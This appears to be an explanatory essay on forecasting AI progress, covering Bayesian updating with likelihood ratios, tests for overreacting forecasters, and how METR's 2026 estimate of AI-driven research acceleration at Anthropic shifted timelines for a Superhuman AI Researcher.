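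In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one meltdown. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which damaged five reactor cores.

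If the calculated rate were right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. Treating the five cores as separate accidents would lower this to 0.4%, but a single tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima by flooding the backup generators. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Rasmussen, because his team studied two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. With three accidents, the true average rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000. The record suggests the calculation was too optimistic, but even half a century of operation isn't enough to rule out the calculated rate.

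An AI forecast also has parts that people can test separately:

| Part of the forecast | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Compare last year's projection with the chips companies installed |
| Current coding uplift | Assign tasks at random to people working with and without AI |
| Effect of faster coding on research | Give some research teams more coding help and compare their progress |
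| Whether AI can replace programmers | Run small projects with no human programmers |
| Time from SAR to TED-AI | None until SAR exists |

The tests of uplift would be especially valuable because the simple calculation for AC is much more sensitive to current uplift and its growth than to the uplift that AC requires. Companies could reduce most of this uncertainty by running experiments today, although they would have to pay some people to work without AI.

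Running projects without human programmers would show whether AI can do the last few tasks, even though those tasks barely affect uplift. If the projects keep stalling, AC is further away than we would estimate from uplift. Success would be weaker evidence than stalling, because small projects may not contain the problems that arise in a large company's code.

Testing every listed part of a forecast can't reveal a missing step, or a cause that makes several parts fail together. A chip shortage, for instance, could slow the growth of computing power, limit how many experiments researchers can run, and make companies ration the AI their programmers use, even if each part had passed its test the year before.

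## Updating the forecast and learning from surprises

New evidence about AI appears every month, so a forecaster who publishes a probability will soon have to decide whether to change it. To update it, the forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one view of the future than under the other.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a "fast world", in which a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives by the end of 2028, and 80% to a "slow world", in which it doesn't. An outside evaluator is about to estimate how much an AI company's progress has sped up. The forecaster thinks the evaluator has a 60% chance of reporting a doubling in the fast world and an 8% chance in the slow one. If the evaluator reports a doubling, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.08, or 7.5. The odds of the fast world rise from 0.25 to 1.875, so its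 probability rises from 20% to 65%.

This answer depends heavily on the 8%. Measurements of AI progress are noisy, so an evaluator in the slow world could report a doubling by mistake. If such mistakes raise the 8% to 20%, the ratio falls to 3 and the forecaster should move only to 43%. Evidence that is equally likely in both worlds has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the forecast, even if it sounds dramatic.

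If the evaluator doesn't report a doubling, the original forecaster should move down to 10%. Before the report, the forecaster sees an 18% chance of moving up to 65% and an 82% chance of moving down to 10%, which average to the current forecast of 20%. The average matches the current forecast for any forecaster who updates correctly, so someone who expects their forecast to be higher next month should raise it today.

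*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. AI forecasters see a lot of weak evidence, such as each new model's benchmark scores, and only occasionally something stronger.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

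METR published one of these stronger pieces of evidence on November 5, 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. Its main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

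METR's overall estimate is that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic's current pace is double the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this guess doesn't cover late 2025, when other causes probably mattered a lot. It treated employees' estimates of a 12x productivity gain as very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into their answers.

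METR also explained how its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the AECI uses tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. It may be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AI was taking over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

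Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI from the doubling and the 80%. One way to get there is to raise the total speed-up to the power of 0.8:

2^0.8 = 1.74

The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4, and that assumes the 80% is exactly right.

For AI progress to go 1.7 times as fast, employees would have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive. Redwood Research's best guess, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that they would have to work four times as fast to speed up progress 1.75-fold.

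### How the AI Futures Project updated

In August, Lifland and colleagues had written that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". With Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, their model gave a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November and a 50% chance of SAR arriving before 2029.

After METR's report, the team kept only the model runs that matched the November speed-up of 1.7. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. It moved later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because runs chosen only for their November value had typically been growing faster. If the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, it doubles every 3.3 months, compared with every 2.1 months if it starts at 0.1. A model that matches only the latest observation can easily have the wrong growth rate.

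The team compared this result with simpler extrapolations. One of them uses research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
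| Extending the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The last one relies on self-reports, which may be exaggerated. The methods also draw largely on recent data from a single company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Keeping only the runs at 1.7 treats METR's estimate as if it were exact. It is better to weight every run by how likely METR would be to arrive at its estimate if that run were true. The table shows how much difference this can make, using invented shares of runs and chances of SAR. The weights come from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.7, which gives about a five-in-six chance that the true value is between 1.2 and 2.4.

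| Speed-up due to AI in November 2026 | Share of runs before | Weight | Share of runs after | Chance of SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 66% | 0.22 | 38% | 5% |
| 1.3x | 20% | 0.56 | 29% | 20% |
| 1.5x | 10% | 0.88 | 23% | 45% |
| 1.7x | 4% | 1.00 | 10% | 85% |

Before METR's report, the overall chance of SAR by the end of 2027 in this example is 15%. Keeping only the runs at 1.7 raises it to 85%, but weighting all the runs raises it to 27%. Most of the runs started out at low speed-ups, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule them out.

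However, the 27% relies on the model's original shares, and the surprise is itself a reason to doubt those. Suppose the forecaster had seen a 20% chance that the model badly underestimated automation, in which case a speed-up of 1.7 had a 40% chance instead of 4%. If the speed-up really is 1.7, the chance that the model had this flaw rises to

(0.2 × 0.40)/(0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 71%

A forecaster who concludes this should give the faster runs more weight than the table does, so 27% would be too low.

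The flaw also makes the February date less credible, because that date comes from the same model. In the median run that matched METR's estimate, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If AI instead sped up research by writing code quickly while people still chose the experiments, SAR could be much further away than these runs imply. The simple extrapolations depend less on the model's details, which is a good reason to prefer their dates to February. Lifland and colleagues also settled on a later date than February. They expect SAR sometime in 2027 and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

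### Objections to the update

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes another reading of the AECI scores, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of this speedup, its contribution would be about 1.3x, and the example above would give SAR only a 20% chance by the end of 2027.

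A one-off jump raises every later score but doesn't make the scores grow faster afterwards, so the models after Mythos are the best test of Ord's reading. Zvi thinks they rule out a single jump, but three models that finished training within about four months make a very short trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR's conclusion mainly rests on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Some people also doubted METR because Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller compared with other companies' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

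The redactions are the most serious difficulty. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check but says publishing the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

Someone outside the company therefore has to judge how often METR would report a doubling that hadn't happened. METR had thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, so it probably wasn't looking for confirmation. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. However, Anthropic held back some data as too sensitive, and METR's range goes as low as 1.3.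 For an outsider, a likelihood ratio of 3 is easier to defend than 7.5.

Zvi objects that forecasters should have moved earlier. About six weeks before METR's report, the document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If that document had a likelihood ratio of 4, a forecaster at 20% should have moved to 50% when it came out, and METR's report would then have needed a ratio of only about 1.9 to take them to 65%. Someone who made the whole move in November also reached 65%, but their forecast was too low for six weeks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and has since said he was seriously wrong.

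Zvi also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. One way to overreact is to count METR's report twice. Lifland and colleagues say the report was the biggest reason for their update, so a reader who has already updated on it should update much less on their forecast. Applying a likelihood ratio of 7.5 twice would take a forecaster from 20% to 93%.

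Other people have hardly moved, or think the evidence supports later dates. In late November, after METR's report, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google should make forecasters expect slower progress. Someone who thinks AI can greatly speed up engineering long before it can run research would expect METR's result in the slow world too. For them the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is reasonable to leave their forecast unchanged, but they should be able to name a result that would change their mind.

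### Testing whether forecasts move too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a way to check for overreaction before anyone knows the outcome. They add up the squared changes in a series of forecasts:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

One measure of a forecast's uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in p, equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

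This follows from the rule that the average of the possible new forecasts must equal the old one. For a single update,

average of (p₁ − p₀)² = average of p₁² − p₀²

The average fall in uncertainty is p₀(1 − p₀) minus the average of p₁(1 − p₁). Since p₁ averages p₀, this also equals the average of p₁² minus p₀². In the opening example, where the forecaster moves from 20% to either 65% or 10%, both quantities are 0.046.

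Suppose someone forecasts SAR by the end of 2028 once a quarter, and gives 50%, 30%, 45%, 25% and 60%. The movement is

0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.1225 = 0.225

Uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. The movement is more than 20 times that fall, which suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news. Someone who gives 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and then 90% probably reacts too slowly, because their movement is only 0.04 while their uncertainty has fallen by 0.16. Forecasters who keep underestimating AI progress, and raise their forecasts a little each time, would produce a series like this.

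The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its new model moved the date for automated coding 3 to 5 years later. A few months afterward, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder (AC) about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. The project explained that progress in coding had been faster than expected. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Both moved their medians earlier again in August and November.

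The test for overreaction needs probabilities for one fixed event, and most of these forecasts are median dates, so moving later and then earlier isn't enough to show overreaction. For AC by January 2030, Kokotajlo's published dates imply about 50% in December 2025 and 88% in August 2026. If we guess 70% for the spring and 95% for November, the movement over the year is 0.08, which is less than the 0.20 fall in uncertainty, so Kokotajlo seems to have moved too slowly. If we include the move in December 2025, the answer depends on what the probability was before it.

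| Guess for the probability before December 2025 | Movement up to November 2026 | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 85% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The same forecaster looks too slow, about right or too quick to react, depending on the guess. The group's August decision to assume no deliberate slowdown can also raise a probability without any news about AI.

Even with exact numbers, one series of forecasts couldn't establish whether a forecaster updates correctly, because movement matches the fall in uncertainty only on average. Suppose a perfect forecaster starts at 50%, moves to 80%, and then learns the outcome. The total movement is 0.13 if the event happens, which it does four times in five, and 0.73 if it doesn't. The average is 0.25, exactly the fall in uncertainty, but someone who saw only a case where the event didn't happen would think this forecaster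 had badly overreacted.

Adding more AI forecasters doesn't help much in testing for overreaction, because they all respond to the same news. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes expected dates moving earlier after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, scepticism growing in 2025, and a sudden reversal in early 2026, while AI kept getting steadily more useful. This looks like overreaction by the whole field, but it is still close to a single series of forecasts. A convincing test would need the same people's forecasts on many unrelated questions.

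### What to record

Running these tests, or scoring a forecast fairly, requires knowing exactly what the forecaster believed and when, which a median date alone doesn't show. The example below continues the opening case, with a prior of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 3.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | December 5, 2026 |
| Event and conditions | SAR at any company, assuming no deliberate slowdown |
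| Distribution | 10% by mid-2027, 43% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029, 90% by 2050 |
| Reasons | Prior of 20% by the end of 2028; METR's November estimate, with a likelihood ratio of 3 |
| What would change the forecast | An outside evaluator reports in mid-2027 on the speed-up due to AI. If it is at least 2.5x, the 43% becomes 63%; if it is lower, 33% |

Other people can check the last row immediately. The current forecast has to equal the average of the two planned ones, weighted by the chance of each result, so 43% makes sense only if the forecaster gives the higher result a one-in-three chance. If they give it a two-in-three chance, the average is 53%, and that should already be their forecast.

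Redwood Research's post about Mythos gives an example of such a plan. If Anthropic's employees really were four times as productive, the author's median for AC would move from 4 years away to about 1.3, and the median for AI matching people at AI research from 5 years to about 2.5. The author estimated at the time that AI sped up their work by about 1.55 times. Anyone who later learns the true figure can check whether the author changed the forecast as much as promised.

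After a surprise, the forecaster should leave the old entry unchanged and add a note about what went wrong. For example, a Redwood Research author had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about 4 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and now thinks it is about 20 times as long. A note this specific shows which number to change in the next forecast, while a note that progress was faster than expected does not.
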